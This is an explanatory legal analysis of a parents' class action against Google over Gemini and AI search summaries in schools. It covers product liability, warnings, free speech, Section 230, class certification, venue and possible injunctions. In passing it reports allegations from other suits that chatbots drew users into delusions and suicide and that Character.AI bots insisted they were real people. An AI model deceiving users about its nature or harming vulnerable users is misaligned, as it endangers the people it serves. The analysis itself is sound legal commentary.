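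In October 2025, a magistrate judge in Marshall let one child's strict liability and negligence claims resume in court, after an arbitrator found that the arbitration clause did not cover them (Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025)). The settlement came less than three months later, and the court apparently never ruled on whether a chatbot is a product.

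Later cases have not yet filled the gap. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a part in a man killing his mother and himself. But Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that the dispute was about whether to wait for similar cases in state court. *Gavalas v Google LLC* (AI Law Wiki), a product liability suit filed in California in March 2026, is a closer match. In it, a father alleges that Gemini drew his 36-year-old son into delusions and then suicide. A ruling in that case that Gemini is a product would help the Texas parents, although the user was an adult and no school was involved.

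### Whether the design was defective

The test for a defective design varies by state, and the plaintiffs come from eight states. Under the Texas statute, they would have to prove that a feasible, safer alternative design existed, and that it could have prevented the injury or greatly reduced the risk without substantially impairing the product's usefulness.

Search without AI answers is a good candidate, judging by Google's older search engine and the Los Angeles block. Google could argue that Search is less useful without the summaries, but a school that bans AI wants only the links.

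Removing Gemini altogether is harder to present as an alternative design, because the alternative has to be a safer version of the same product. In *Caterpillar v. Shears* (1995), the Texas Supreme Court said that a motorcycle with two extra wheels and a cab would be safer but would no longer be a motorcycle. By the same reasoning, removing the AI from a chatbot would not make it a safer chatbot. The parents could avoid this problem by treating Google's whole education suite as the product and Gemini as one removable part. If a judge treated Gemini itself as the product, they could propose a version that gave hints by default or alerted an adult when a child mentioned self-harm.

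The kind of injury also matters, because the Texas statute covers claims for damages over personal injury, death or damage to property. Self-harm would count, but weaker math skills probably would not. The parents' objection about learning has better experimental support than their objection about emotional harm. The emotional harm objection fits the law better, but no public evidence links that harm to the 11 children in the case.

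The parents have a further difficulty because they want a court order rather than money. Product liability law mainly compensates people for injuries, and judges seldom use it to take a product off the market. Regulators usually do that through recalls.

### Warnings and causation

The parents also claim that Google failed to warn of the dangers. In *Garcia*, the mother alleged that she would have stopped her son from using Character.AI had she known about them, and Conway accepted this as enough at the early stage. A parent who did not know that a school laptop had AI could make a similar allegation. Google may reply that it told its customers, the schools, and left them to inform families.

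A warning would now come too late for the eight plaintiffs because they already know the risks they are suing over. Under the Florida law that Conway applied, people who know about a danger cannot blame an injury on the lack of a warning. An order requiring warnings might help other families, but Google could question whether these parents have standing to ask for one.

The parents must also prove that the alleged defect caused the injury. *Garcia* offers little guidance on this, because Conway took the mother's account as true. At trial, each family would need records of the child's questions and Gemini's answers, schoolwork from before and after the child started using Gemini, and probably an expert witness. An experiment showing that a chatbot can harm learning would not prove that Gemini harmed a particular child in Oklahoma.

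### Google's likely defences

Google has not yet set out its legal defence. Similar cases suggest that it will rely on at least three arguments.

#### Free speech

The defendants in *Garcia* argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output because users have a right to receive it. Conway agreed that a company could invoke its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person is choosing a message when an AI model selects what to remove from a website.

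AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from a conservative think tank, calls Conway's ruling unfortunate, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from a free-speech group, describes her analysis as cursory. These critics have a point, since a pupil can learn about the Civil War from a chatbot's answer much as from a book. But the law can hold speakers responsible for some kinds of speech. In July, a court ordered Google to defend a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)).

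The free-speech defence could be stronger in Texas than it was in Florida. Garcia wanted compensation for something that had already happened, but the Texas parents want to stop future output, and courts are especially suspicious of orders that block speech in advance. Giving schools an off switch would raise this problem much less than a ban would, because each school would decide for itself.

#### Section 230

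Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why a person defamed in a forum post usually has to sue the writer rather than the forum.

Gemini writes its own answers, so Google may struggle to argue that they came from somebody else. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text composed by AI might fall outside Section 230 for this reason. Google has a better argument for AI Overviews, which summarise and link to other people's web pages, but Google still composes the summaries and itself chose not to offer an off switch. The National Law Review treats the reach of Section 230 as one of the main open questions in the OpenAI cases. Conway did not settle the question, because the defendants in Florida relied mainly on free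 speech and the claim that Character.AI was not a product.

#### The school's decision

Google says schools control the technology in their classrooms. In court, it could argue that a district that turned on Gemini caused any harm that followed, or that the district's consent covers the use of pupils' data. Google made the second argument in the *Schwarz* privacy case.

The first argument is strongest for the Gemini chatbot. It is weak for AI Overviews before January, because schools had no setting to turn them off. Under the November policy, Google will be able to say that a school chose Search with AI, and the parents will answer that the school's only alternative was to have no Search.

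### What the other claims add

A negligence claim would avoid the argument over whether software is a product, but the parents would have to prove that Google was careless. In *Garcia*, Conway found that the mother had alleged enough because releasing Character.AI created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. The Texas parents could cite Google's 2024 papers to show that the risk was foreseeable, and the short notice before the August rollout as a sign of carelessness.

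The privacy claim requires details about what Google did with the data, but not proof that a child learned less or became ill. In 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed a similar suit against Instructure, which makes the classroom software Canvas. The judge wrote that the parents were "not entitled to use litigation as a fishing expedition" to find out whether the company had misused data, according to The Recorder (2025).

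The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act is more promising on remedies because it expressly lets consumers ask for an injunction. The Texas families would first have to qualify as consumers, meaning people who seek or acquire goods or services by purchase or lease. Texas courts have sometimes included people who benefit from another person's purchase, so a pupil with a school-bought Chromebook might qualify, but a pupil using free software would have a harder case.

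The Texas families would also need to identify a deception or unconscionable conduct. Garcia's claim under a similar Florida law survived because she alleged that Character.AI's chatbots insisted they were real people. Gemini generally tells pupils that it is a computer, so the families would need something else, such as a misleading assurance that the product was safe for children.

### Whether eight parents can represent everyone

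Rule 23(b)(2) of the federal court rules allows a class action for an injunction if the defendant's conduct toward the class makes one order suitable for all its members. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court also required a common question whose answer would settle an issue central to every member's claim. Whether Google lets schools have Search without AI is such a question, but whether Gemini harmed a child's learning depends on the child.

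Google has already defeated a proposed class action by Chrome users on similar grounds. In June 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that the users differed too much in what they had understood and agreed to, and that they had identified no current promise by Google that would justify an injunction (Bloomberg Law, *Google Chrome Data Privacy Suit Can't Proceed as Class Action*, 2025). The Texas parents can reduce this problem by challenging Google's nationwide settings, which are the same regardless of what each family understood.

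Pupils' situations still vary widely. A third-grader whose school has turned on the Gemini app doesn't have the same complaint as a Los Angeles senior whose school laptop blocks it. In *M.D. v. Perry* (2012), the Fifth Circuit threw out a class of about 12,000 Texas foster children because the trial judge had not adequately explained how their varied complaints shared a common answer. A court later approved narrower classes, so the parents in the Gemini case might do better with separate groups for younger children or for pupils whose schools ban AI.

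Families also disagree about Gemini. Members of a Rule 23(b)(2) class normally have no right to leave it, so parents who like Gemini could be represented in a lawsuit to remove it. Google can cite this conflict to argue that the eight plaintiffs do not represent the whole class. Requiring parental consent would cause less conflict than removing Gemini.

### Why the case might move to California

Google will probably ask to move the case to Northern California, where it has its headquarters and presumably many of the relevant engineers and documents. The *Schwarz* and *Gavalas* cases are already there. A judge can transfer a case for the convenience of parties and witnesses, but the Fifth Circuit requires Google to show that California is clearly more convenient. In *In re TikTok* (2023), that court ordered another Texas trial judge to send a case to Northern California, largely because most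 of the evidence and witnesses were outside Texas.

Google could also argue that a Texas court cannot hear the out-of-state families' claims. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the Supreme Court held that California courts could not hear product claims against a company based elsewhere by people from other states whose injuries had no connection with California. Google is based in California, and a child in Indiana who used Gemini at school has no obvious link to Texas. The Texas parents could probably sue Google in Marshall, but the seven others might have to sue in California.

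Losing Marshall would matter less than in a suit for money, because a judge normally decides whether to grant an injunction, and there may be no jury.

### How far an order could reach

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a birthright citizenship case, the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably cannot issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. But it left plaintiffs free to seek wider orders through class actions. If a judge approves the class, the parents could therefore win relief for millions of children rather than 11.

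| Order | If only the eight families win | If a national class wins |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Gemini | Google removes it from the 11 children's accounts, or perhaps their schools | Google removes it for every child in the class |
| Require parental consent | Google needs permission from these parents | Google needs permission from every parent in the class |
| Add an off switch for AI in Search | Google provides it to these children's schools | Google provides it to every school that class members attend |

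Other districts could get the off switch even if the court doesn't certify a class. Once Google had built it for one district, refusing it to the others would be hard to defend. *CASA* allows other people to benefit incidentally from an order that a plaintiff needs.

The order would bind Google but not the schools, which are not defendants. It would still affect schools, because they could not turn on a product that Google no longer offered them. Google might argue that the districts' interests are so important that the case cannot go ahead without the districts. Joining more than 10,000 districts would be impractical, so a judge might hear from a few that asked to take part. New York might support a switch, while a district that had built lessons around Gemini might oppose removal.

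Districts can also sue. More than 1,000 have made claims over social media's effects on students, some against Google, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026). A district would not have to prove harm to a particular child's learning to show that Google was refusing to supply Search without AI.

### The steps ahead

The order may vary, but the case is likely to go through these steps:

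1. Google responds. It normally has 21 days after the parents formally deliver the complaint, or 60 if it agrees to skip formal delivery. It will probably ask the judge to dismiss the case, which would test standing and whether the software can count as a product.
2. The judge decides whether the case stays in Marshall. A move to California would also change which appeals court reviews it.
3. The parents may ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would apply until the end of the case. They would have to show that they are likely to win and that their children would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime.
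4. In discovery, the two sides exchange evidence, which could include Google's internal plans and the children's school and medical records.
5. The judge decides whether to approve the class, and which families belong to it.
6. Either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The parents would then need evidence for each part of a claim and could no longer rely on their allegations.
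7. At trial, the judge would decide whether Google broke the law and, if so, whether to order removal, parental consent or something narrower. The losing side could appeal.

The parties could settle at any point, as Google did in the Character.AI cases. Because the parents aren't claiming money, they and Google would bargain mainly over settings. For example, Google could offer schools an off switch in Search without agreeing that Gemini is defective. If the judge had already approved the class, the judge would also have to approve any settlement on its behalf.
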